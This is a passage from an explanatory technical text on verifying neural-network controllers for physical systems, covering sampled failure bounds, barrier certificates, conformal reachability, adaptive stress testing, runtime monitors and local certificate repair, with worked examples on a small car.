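Rickard and colleagues compared these bounds with the ones from simply counting failures, using 1,000 runs and the same confidence each time:

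| System | Certificate bound | Bound from counting failures | Time to train the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two variables, every run safe | 4.4% | 1.1% | 2 hours |
| Eight variables, every run safe | 1.9% | 1.1% | 0.3 seconds |
| Two variables, some runs unsafe | 38.7% | 3.8% | 9 hours |

The eight-variable system was easier, probably because its starting and unsafe states were easy to separate. In the last system, about 1.3% of runs entered the unsafe region, so the certificate's bound of 38.7% is very loose.

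For anyone who wants only the chance of failure, counting failures is better, because it took a few seconds and gave a lower bound than the certificate in every case. Rickard and colleagues acknowledge this alternative, and value the certificate mainly as a step towards designing controllers. The certificate does not prove that the safe set is invariant, because nobody has checked the third condition at states that the runs didn't visit.

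They also compared their method with an earlier one that samples single steps across the state space and, if it succeeds, rules out every unsafe run. For a motor with two state variables, the earlier method needed 257,149 steps to do this with 99% confidence, while theirs used 1,000 runs to bound the risk at 1% with the same confidence. Each run contains many steps, so the difference in data is smaller than it looks. With four variables, even 10¹⁹ steps would not have given the earlier method a useful level of confidence, but 1,000 runs still gave a bound of 2.0%.

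### Between two recorded moments

A log records the car's state only at certain moments, so it could miss the car leaving the safe set and returning between them. When counting failures, the verifier can account for this with a bound on how fast the state changes. Inside the ellipse, the small car's state moves by at most 0.045 in 0.01 seconds, so she can count any run with a recorded state within 0.045 of the edge as a failure. Runs from the permitted starts stay far enough inside that this does not change the count.

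Certificates need more care because their third condition limits a rate. In their continuous-time paper, Rickard and colleagues lower that limit by the safety margin mentioned earlier. This requires a Lipschitz constant for the dynamics, which the discrete-time version didn't need.

The margin can require very frequent log records. In a 20-second run from the permitted starts, the small car's B could fall from 0.91 to 0 before the car left the ellipse, which allows an average fall of 0.046 per second. Once the car has settled on the path, B hardly changes, so the margin has to be below 0.046. With the constants for the whole ellipse, the margin is about 114 times the time step, so the log would need a record every 0.4 milliseconds. Two-second runs would allow a time step ten times as long.

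Rickard and colleagues tested the continuous-time method on a two-variable jet-engine model. They got a bound of about 1.5% with 99% confidence from 1,000 runs and six minutes of computation. They used only 100 runs for a four-variable system, and the bound was 21%.

### Predicting where a run will go

Conformal prediction gives a region for each moment of the run instead of a verdict on the whole run. If none of the regions overlaps the unsafe states, the car stays safe with at least the stated probability. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, compute the regions as follows:

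1. Fit a simple model to some of the runs, and use it to predict where all permitted starts and inputs could lead.
2. Set aside other runs for calibration, and score each by its largest prediction error at any time step.
3. Choose one of the highest scores as a threshold.
4. Enlarge the predicted region at every time step to allow for errors up to this threshold.

Each run has only one score, so longer runs don't require more calibration runs. Fifty-nine are enough to get regions that contain 95% of new runs with 95% confidence, by the same reasoning as for the zero-failure bound. If the threshold is the highest of the 59 scores, it is too low only if all of them fall in the lowest 95% of the score distribution, which has a probability of 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%.

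Many applications of conformal prediction give a weaker guarantee than this. Their 95% coverage is an average over all possible calibration sets, so coverage can be lower with the set actually collected. With 100 calibration runs, Huang and colleagues found that the usual threshold, the fifth-highest score, covered fewer than 95% of new runs in 44% of repetitions. Using the second-highest score reduced this to 3.7% of repetitions but made the regions 27% larger by volume. A verifier has only one calibration set and one car, so she needs the stricter guarantee.

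*Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) compares conformal prediction with the holdout method, which counts how many fresh runs fall outside a region fixed beforehand. With 1,500 test runs, the average bound on the chance of falling outside was 2.3% for the holdout method and 2.8% for conformal prediction. Conformal prediction has to fix its error rate in advance, so using the observed number of failures requires an extra correction. Dietrich and colleagues generally recommend the holdout method for such bounds and consider conformal prediction more useful for resizing a region that fits badly.

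Neither method finds every state the car can reach. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) points out that a conformal region can contain a new run with the promised probability and still be far from the full set of reachable states.

### What the bound leaves out

The bound is an average over the starting distribution, so a small group of starts can always fail even when the bound is low. With starts spread evenly over 0.6 metres, a failure chance of 0.3% could come from a strip 1.8 millimetres wide in which every run fails. If a kerb at the depot lines the cars up on that strip, they will all fail. The verifier can allow for some change in the starts, because if no region becomes more than ten times as likely as in her tests, the failure chance is at most ten times her bound, or 3%. This limit does not apply to starts she never sampled.

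The claim also doesn't cover runs longer than the tested ones. An hour of driving contains 180 runs of 20 seconds. Even if every 20-second stretch began from the tested distribution, a 0.3% chance of failure per stretch would give a 42% chance of at least one failure in an hour. In reality, each stretch begins in the state where the last one ended, with warmer tyres, rather than from the tested distribution.

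Changes to the road or the car can matter far more than the statistics. In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) studied a learned controller for the J-turn, in which a reversing car spins through 180 degrees. Its reported success rate was 90% on dry asphalt from a single initial condition. They simulated 1,152 combinations of other conditions, including rain and different waiting times before the start. Only 18.7% of the runs turned the car by the right angle, and 16.9% also left it settled enough to keep driving.

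The environment accounts for only part of this striking drop, because many of the trials also changed the speed and angle at which the controller switches from one phase of the turn to the next. Changing these amounts to testing a different controller. The 16.9% is also not an estimate of the success rate on the road, since a grid of conditions isn't a random sample of real driving.

Huang and colleagues measured the effect of changing both the starts and the controller more cleanly, on a simulated linear system with five variables. Two simpler methods, which calibrate on the recorded states themselves, covered about 98% of runs like the calibration runs. When every run started at a corner of the starting set and held an extreme input, coverage fell to 67% for one method and 11% for the other. The full method still covered every test run, with regions about six times as large. It calibrates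 only the model's prediction error, and changing the starts and the controller changes that error only if the model is wrong. The full method therefore protects well against a retrained controller on a familiar road, but it would fail on the verge, where the model has errors that don't appear in any calibration run.

*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* assumes that runs sampled from each start during training are representative of those in deployment. It calls this assumption trivial, but for a physical machine this is the assumption that most needs evidence.

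A verifier who counts failures needs new runs after any retraining, since a small change in the weights can change what happens from a rare starting state. She also has to account for the number of controllers she tests. Suppose a team tests 20 controllers, each with a 0.3% chance of failure per run, on 1,000 runs each. Each controller has about a 5% chance of finishing with no failures, so the chance that at least one does is 64%. To keep 95% confidence in whichever controller she picks, she can divide the allowed 5% chance of error by 20, which doubles the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.3% to 0.6%. Fixing a fault and retesting until there are no failures creates the same problem.

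Using runs for both training and testing also needs a correction, such as the count of decisive runs, or else a separate set of test runs. Dietrich and colleagues tried different ways of splitting 3,000 runs of a chaotic oscillator between fitting a region and testing it, at a confidence of one in a billion:

| Runs for fitting | Runs for testing | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,990 | 77.6% |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | 1.8% |
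| 2,990 | 10 | 87.4% |

With ten runs for fitting, the region was too small and many test runs fell outside it. If only ten runs are kept for testing, they prove very little at that confidence level, even if all ten stay inside the region. Using all 3,000 runs for fitting, with a correction based on how many of them were decisive, gave 3.5% and took 22 minutes instead of about 15 seconds.

### Searching for a failing run

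Random runs are an inefficient way to find rare failures. Adaptive stress testing, described by Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), uses reinforcement learning to search for them. The learning program chooses disturbances in the environment, such as wind, sensor noise or the movements of other vehicles, while the tested controller responds as usual. The search does not need access to boundary states. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) describes a simulator interface with little more than a reset to a given initial state and a function that takes one step under a chosen disturbance.

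Silvetti and colleagues search for inputs that violate a requirement, whereas adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failing run. The search program receives a fixed reward if the run ends in failure and otherwise a penalty equal to the miss distance, which measures how far the run was from failing. At each step it also receives the logarithm of the probability density of the disturbance it chose, so less likely disturbances give a lower reward.

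Suppose the wind on the small car follows a normal distribution. Ten gusts of one standard deviation lower the total reward by 5 compared with still air, while one gust of five standard deviations lowers it by 12.5. If both would push the car out of the ellipse, the program ranks the ten moderate gusts higher because their probability density is about 1,800 times as high. An engineer learns more from that run than from one with a gust so extreme that no controller could survive it.

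A second version works when the program cannot read or set the simulator's state. The program chooses the random seeds from which the simulator produces its disturbances, and returns to an earlier point by replaying the seeds from the start. Lee and colleagues needed this for ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that they received as compiled software with hidden internal state. They searched simulated encounters for likely near-collisions and reported them to the developers. They also looked for encounters in which ACAS X failed but the older system, TCAS, did not.

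Newer work focuses on controllers that rarely fail. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) starts from the tasks likely to be hardest, while still spreading its tests across the input space.

If a search finds no failure, the controller may still be unsafe. The search tries finitely many runs, and it can converge on one kind of near miss without reaching a quite different failure. It also can't find failures caused by disturbances that the simulator leaves out, such as a verge. Lee and colleagues say that such search methods generally can't prove that no failures exist.

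The verifier also can't use the search's runs in the zero-failure formula. Ten thousand search runs without a failure don't give a bound of 0.03%, because each run depended on the ones before it and none came from the distribution she wants to make a claim about. The search is best done first, while the engineers can still fix the failures it finds. She then freezes the controller and draws new random runs to compute the bound.

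### Choosing between this claim and a boundary check

Whole-run sampling is the better choice if the verifier can reproduce the conditions of use but can't bring the system to its boundary. It works well for a delivery robot that always leaves from the same dock, follows a route of fixed length and then stops for inspection. It also works well for a system with dozens of state variables, since the number of runs needed doesn't grow with the dimension.

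The tolerable failure rate matters just as much. Showing with 95% confidence that a controller fails at most once in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and a limit of one in a million takes about three million. At 20 seconds each, three million runs would take a real car nearly two years of continuous driving. A fast simulator can complete them, but at such low failure rates the difference between the simulator and the real car is probably a bigger risk than any the runs could reveal.

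A boundary check is worth its extra assumptions if the car has to drive indefinitely or if the distribution of its starting states is unknown. A valid barrier function covers every starting state inside the safe set, however unlikely, for as long as the dynamics stay the same. It still applies after a gust pushes the car into an unusual state, if the car is still inside the set and the gust has passed.

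The verifier can also combine the two claims. If she can prove the barrier condition on a smaller ellipse around the path, she needs the sampled runs only to show that the car reaches that ellipse from its permitted starts without failing on the way. Those runs can be short, and the barrier function covers the rest of the drive.

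## Checking the certificate while the system runs

If a gust of wind pushes the small car onto the verge, the car reaches states that the verifier had no way to test. She can't prove anything about them in advance, but a monitor, a program that runs alongside the controller, can check the barrier condition when the car gets there. This check doesn't require a reset because the car is already in the state being checked.

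### Comparing consecutive observations

Yu and colleagues designed two monitors for black-box systems. The simpler one, CertPM, warns if the system is in an unsafe state, if B is negative, or if B is falling too fast. For the last check, it estimates the Lie derivative of B from the values at two consecutive observations, adds the earlier value, and warns if the sum is negative. B may therefore fall slowly when the system is well inside the safe set, but may not fall at all on the boundary.

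Suppose the gust leaves the small car at (0.95, 0), on the verge with k = 15. B is 0.098 there and 0.062 a tenth of a second later. B is falling at 0.36 per second, faster than the permitted 0.098, so CertPM warns. The car is still inside the ellipse and leaves it 0.13 seconds later. A monitor that checked only for unsafe states would not have warned until then.

Observations this far apart give only a rough estimate of the Lie derivative. Even without the verge, the bound on the time-step error would be about 5.7, so neither a warning nor its absence proves anything about the derivative's exact value.

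### Estimating the time left

The other monitor, PredPM, estimates how soon the system could enter an unsafe state, how soon B could become negative and how soon B could start falling too fast. It assumes a limit on acceleration and searches for the accelerations that would make each of these happen soonest. For example, a car half a metre from a kerb and approaching it at 1 metre per second would hit it in 0.5 seconds at constant speed. If the car can accelerate towards the kerb at 2 metres per second squared, it could hit it in 0.37 seconds.

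PredPM warns if any of the three times is below a threshold set by the user. (The formula in the paper has this inequality the wrong way round, but the text makes the intention clear.) In the drone and ship runs that Yu and colleagues plot, the estimate for B reached zero before the estimate for the unsafe states did, so the barrier function gave an earlier warning. However, the search uses gradient descent, which may miss the fastest route to danger, so the system could have less time than PredPM estimates.

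*Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems* (Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues, 2024) instead extrapolates from the last few observed states. It estimates the state's velocity, acceleration and, optionally, higher derivatives from past differences, then uses them to predict the next states and the value of B at each. With observations every 0.05 seconds, a quadratic prediction made 0.1 seconds after the gust has the small car leaving the ellipse at 0.25 seconds, and a constant-velocity prediction has it leaving at 0.26 seconds. The car actually leaves at 0.23 seconds.

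In tests on a one-tenth-scale racing car with 70 different controllers and on a simulated F-16 fighter jet, the method predicted safety violations better than the constant-velocity method common in autonomous driving. Its error bound grows with the length of the prediction, and computing it requires limits on the derivatives of the motion during the predicted period. Someone who doesn't know about the verge can't supply those limits. The extrapolation also continues the recent trend, so it can't anticipate the verge before the car is on it.

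Qin and colleagues use the map of certified and uncertified boundary regions from their check to mark states on a curve inside the safe set. The marked states are those from which the car might reach an uncertified region within 50 time steps if the road bends as sharply as possible. A human operator can take over when the car enters a marked state and doesn't have to watch the rest of the time. With the 20-millisecond steps of the TORCS competition software, 50 steps would be one second, which gives a driver who wasn't paying attention very little time to react.

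They illustrate this monitor but report no results on how often it warns or whether a takeover succeeds. The monitor also gives no warning about a boundary region that passed the check by mistake.

### Verifying the region ahead

Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, replace the estimates with a formal check of the states that the system could reach soon. Their method treats the controller as a black box, but it needs a model of the system and limits on the actions the controller can choose. The barrier function is a ReLU network and so consists of many small linear pieces. At every observation, the monitor does the following:

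1. Compute a region that contains every state the system could reach within the lookahead time under any permitted actions.
2. If this region contains no unsafe state, wait for the next observation.
3. Otherwise, search between the current state and an unsafe one for a piece that the boundary B = 0 passes through.
4. Check the barrier condition on that piece, then on neighbouring boundary pieces within the region.
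5. If any piece fails, trigger the fail-safe.

This takes far less work than checking the whole boundary, because a single run visits only a tiny part of the state space. But each check must finish before the next observation, and it must cover the time the fail-safe needs plus two observation intervals, because the system keeps moving for up to one interval while the monitor computes and for another until the next result arrives. If a car needs one second to stop and the monitor observes it every 0.1 seconds, the check must cover 1.2 seconds.

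They tested the method on a simulated satellite approaching another one, with six state variables and a new action every 0.1 seconds. The check took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even when it looked 20 seconds ahead. SEEV, the exact verifier, needed 50 and 253 seconds to verify two small barrier networks completely. It hadn't finished with a larger network after two hours, but the monitor found violations in that one.

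These times are encouraging, but they are averages, and the guarantee requires every check to finish in time. The slowest checks are likely to come near the boundary, where there are more pieces to verify and less time to react.

The method also depends on the accuracy of its model. If the model leaves out the verge, so does the predicted region. A verifier who has only a fitted model would have to enlarge the region by the model's error bound, which brings back the problem of justifying that bound.

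### Telling a bad certificate from bad luck

In a system with random disturbances, B can move the wrong way for a few steps even if the certificate is valid. A monitor that warned every time this happened would be useless. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, therefore collect evidence over the whole run. Their B is never negative, is low inside the safe set and is at least 1 outside it. The certificate requires that B not rise on average from any safe state. If that holds, the chance of ever leaving the safe set is at most the value of B at the start.

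The monitor works like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets at every step that B will rise. If the stake is λ and B changes by δ, the money is multiplied by 1 + λδ. If the certificate is valid, B doesn't rise on average, so the gambler's expected money never exceeds one unit, no matter how the gambler chooses stakes from past observations. The chance that the money ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, so a monitor that raises an alarm at 20 has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the entire run, however often it checks. Repeating an ordinary 5% test at every step would give a much higher chance of a false alarm.

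The monitor stakes more if B has recently been rising steadily, and nothing if B has been falling. It never stakes more than 1/B, so its money can't fall below zero. If B rises by a tenth of its value at every step and the monitor stakes the maximum, the money passes 20 after 32 steps. If B alternately rises and falls by a tenth, every two steps multiply the money by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so the monitor raises no alarm.

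Because the stake is limited, the money can't grow faster than B during a steady rise, so an alarm requires B to reach 20 times its starting value. A run that starts with B at 0.1 and drifts steadily outwards would normally reach B = 1 and leave the safe set without an alarm.

Cao and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs from each of 1,000 starting states in several small systems. In two systems with valid certificates, at most 0.9% of the runs from any starting state raised an alarm, compared with the 5% limit. With two invalid certificates, the alarm rate exceeded 5% for about 80% of the starting states.

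They also tested the monitor on a simulated robot arm whose neural controller takes camera images and written instructions as input. They introduced faults such as a rotated motion command or a constant force on the hand, and counted a run as unsafe if the arm left its workspace. Without a monitor, 46.1% of the 180 faulty runs were unsafe. When an alarm stopped the arm and locked its brakes, the result depended on how the alarm threshold changed during the run:

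| Threshold early in the run | Limit on false alarms per run | Unsafe runs with the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Lower than at the end | 27% | 10.6% |
| Constant | 10% | 22.2% |
| Higher than at the end | 10% | 36.1% |

The best result, 10.6%, therefore comes with a much weaker guarantee against false alarms, although none of the 30 runs without a fault triggered an alarm at any of these settings.

The guarantee also covers only one run at a time. Over 1,000 runs with a valid certificate, a 5% limit allows 50 false alarms on average. Raising the threshold from 20 to 20,000 would keep the chance of any false alarm across those runs below 5%, but real faults would take longer to detect.

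An alarm is evidence that the certificate is wrong, but it doesn't necessarily mean the system will become unsafe. In one of the small systems, 47% of runs triggered an alarm and none left the safe set.

### Acting on a warning

On the verge, the small car leaves the ellipse 0.13 seconds after CertPM's warning. Suppose a backup controller can turn the car right at 1 radian per second. If the backup takes over within those 0.13 seconds, the car stays inside. If it takes over within about 0.46 seconds, the car leaves the ellipse but comes back. After that, the verge pushes the car outwards too strongly for the backup to recover. A human who needs a second to react would take over with the car 1.8 metres from the path and heading away from it at 17 degrees.

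In the unsafe robot-arm runs where the monitor raised an alarm before the arm left the workspace, the median time between the two was 2.6 seconds. In other unsafe runs, the arm left within about two seconds of the start, before the monitor had collected enough evidence to raise an alarm.

The fallback matters as much as the warning that triggers it. An arm with locked brakes is usually safe, but a drone can't safely stop its motors in flight. Even for the arm, stopping didn't help the robot complete its task. It succeeded in 5.6% of the faulty runs with the stop and 6.7% without it.

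The backup also has to work in the states where the warning comes, and often nobody could test these states. The verifier can avoid part of this problem by triggering the backup earlier. If the backup takes over whenever the small car leaves the ellipse where B equals 0.52, it starts at most 0.8 metres from the path, where she has recordings. This causes more unnecessary takeovers, and a strong enough gust could still carry the car past the ellipse between two observations.

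### What silence means

A monitor would have raised no alarm in the 1,000 runs from the permitted starts, because none of them reached the verge. A longer lookahead helps only if the monitor has a correct model of what lies ahead. The certificate for the satellite's larger network was invalid in all 323 runs, but looking 4 seconds ahead found violations in only 5 of them, and looking 20 seconds ahead found violations in 164.

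As in the previous section, runs that trigger no warning still let the verifier bound the chance that a similar run would trigger one. The verifier can't use this bound to make claims about boundary states that none of the runs visited.

### Retraining on flagged states

Yu and colleagues also use the warnings to repair the controller and the barrier function. They run the system from randomly chosen permitted starting states and save every state the monitor flags. They sort these into starting states, unsafe states and states with B ≥ 0, then retrain both networks to reduce violations of each group's condition. If the controller is already good enough, they can keep it fixed and retrain only the barrier function.

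They tested this on the drone that Sablas had trained to fly among 1,024 others, monitoring 1,000 runs to collect the new training data. The baseline saved only states in which the drone was already unsafe. The table gives shares of flying time, averaged over 50 further runs:

| | Before retraining | Baseline | CertPM | PredPM, fewest flagged states | PredPM, most flagged states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
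| Flagged states | – | 878 | 548 | 146 | 1,000 |
| Time in safe states | 93.99% | 96.61% | 99.13% | 99.06% | 99.09% |
| Time with B ≥ 0 | 87.03% | – | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Time with B not falling too fast | 45.38% | – | 90.66% | 90.11% | 91.67% |

Monitoring the barrier function helped, since CertPM had a higher safety rate and fewer flagged states than the baseline. The differences between the monitors are too small to rank them.

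The repaired barrier function is still not a valid certificate. With CertPM, the drone spent 0.87% of its time in unsafe states, about one second of each two-minute run, although B was always non-negative. B must therefore be non-negative at some unsafe states, which violates a basic barrier condition. Yu and colleagues say that their method doesn't guarantee a correct result and could make a controller worse, though they never saw this happen. They recommend it for controllers that are already safe at least 90% of the time.

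For the ship, the controller was already safe nearly all the time, so they retrained only the barrier function. Two rounds of retraining, with 15,000 and 20,000 monitored runs, greatly reduced the number of violations.

Retraining either network can invalidate the verifier's earlier checks. A new controller changes the motion at the boundary states she has tested, and a new barrier function moves the boundary. In either case she has to repeat the boundary check, and a new controller also requires new random runs. If a network is retrained after every warning, the system may never stay the same long enough for her to verify it.

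In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) respond to a new obstacle by drawing a box around it and keeping the old controller and certificate everywhere else. Inside the box, they first try to keep the old certificate network and change only its last-layer weights, which they can compute quickly with linear programming. If that fails, they also adjust the controller, and as a last resort they retrain both the controller and certificate networks. They then check that no run can become unsafe by crossing into or out of the box.

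Most repairs took between 10 and 90 seconds, though the first one for a pendulum took over 15 minutes. Retraining everything took 18 to 25 minutes for the first obstacle in three of the four test systems, and usually failed to finish within two hours for later obstacles. But the local method still needs access to the states inside the box, because it evaluates the dynamics on a grid of those states and requires the dynamics' Lipschitz constants.

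The same idea can save work without such access. Suppose the small car's engineers keep B and change the controller only where the car is more than 0.8 metres from the path. The Lie derivatives measured at boundary states within 0.8 metres of the path are still correct, because the motion there hasn't changed. The 1,000 random runs also remain valid, since none went farther than 0.35 metres from the path. The verifier needs new measurements only for the two ends of the ellipse and for any gap between samples that crosses the 0.8-metre line.
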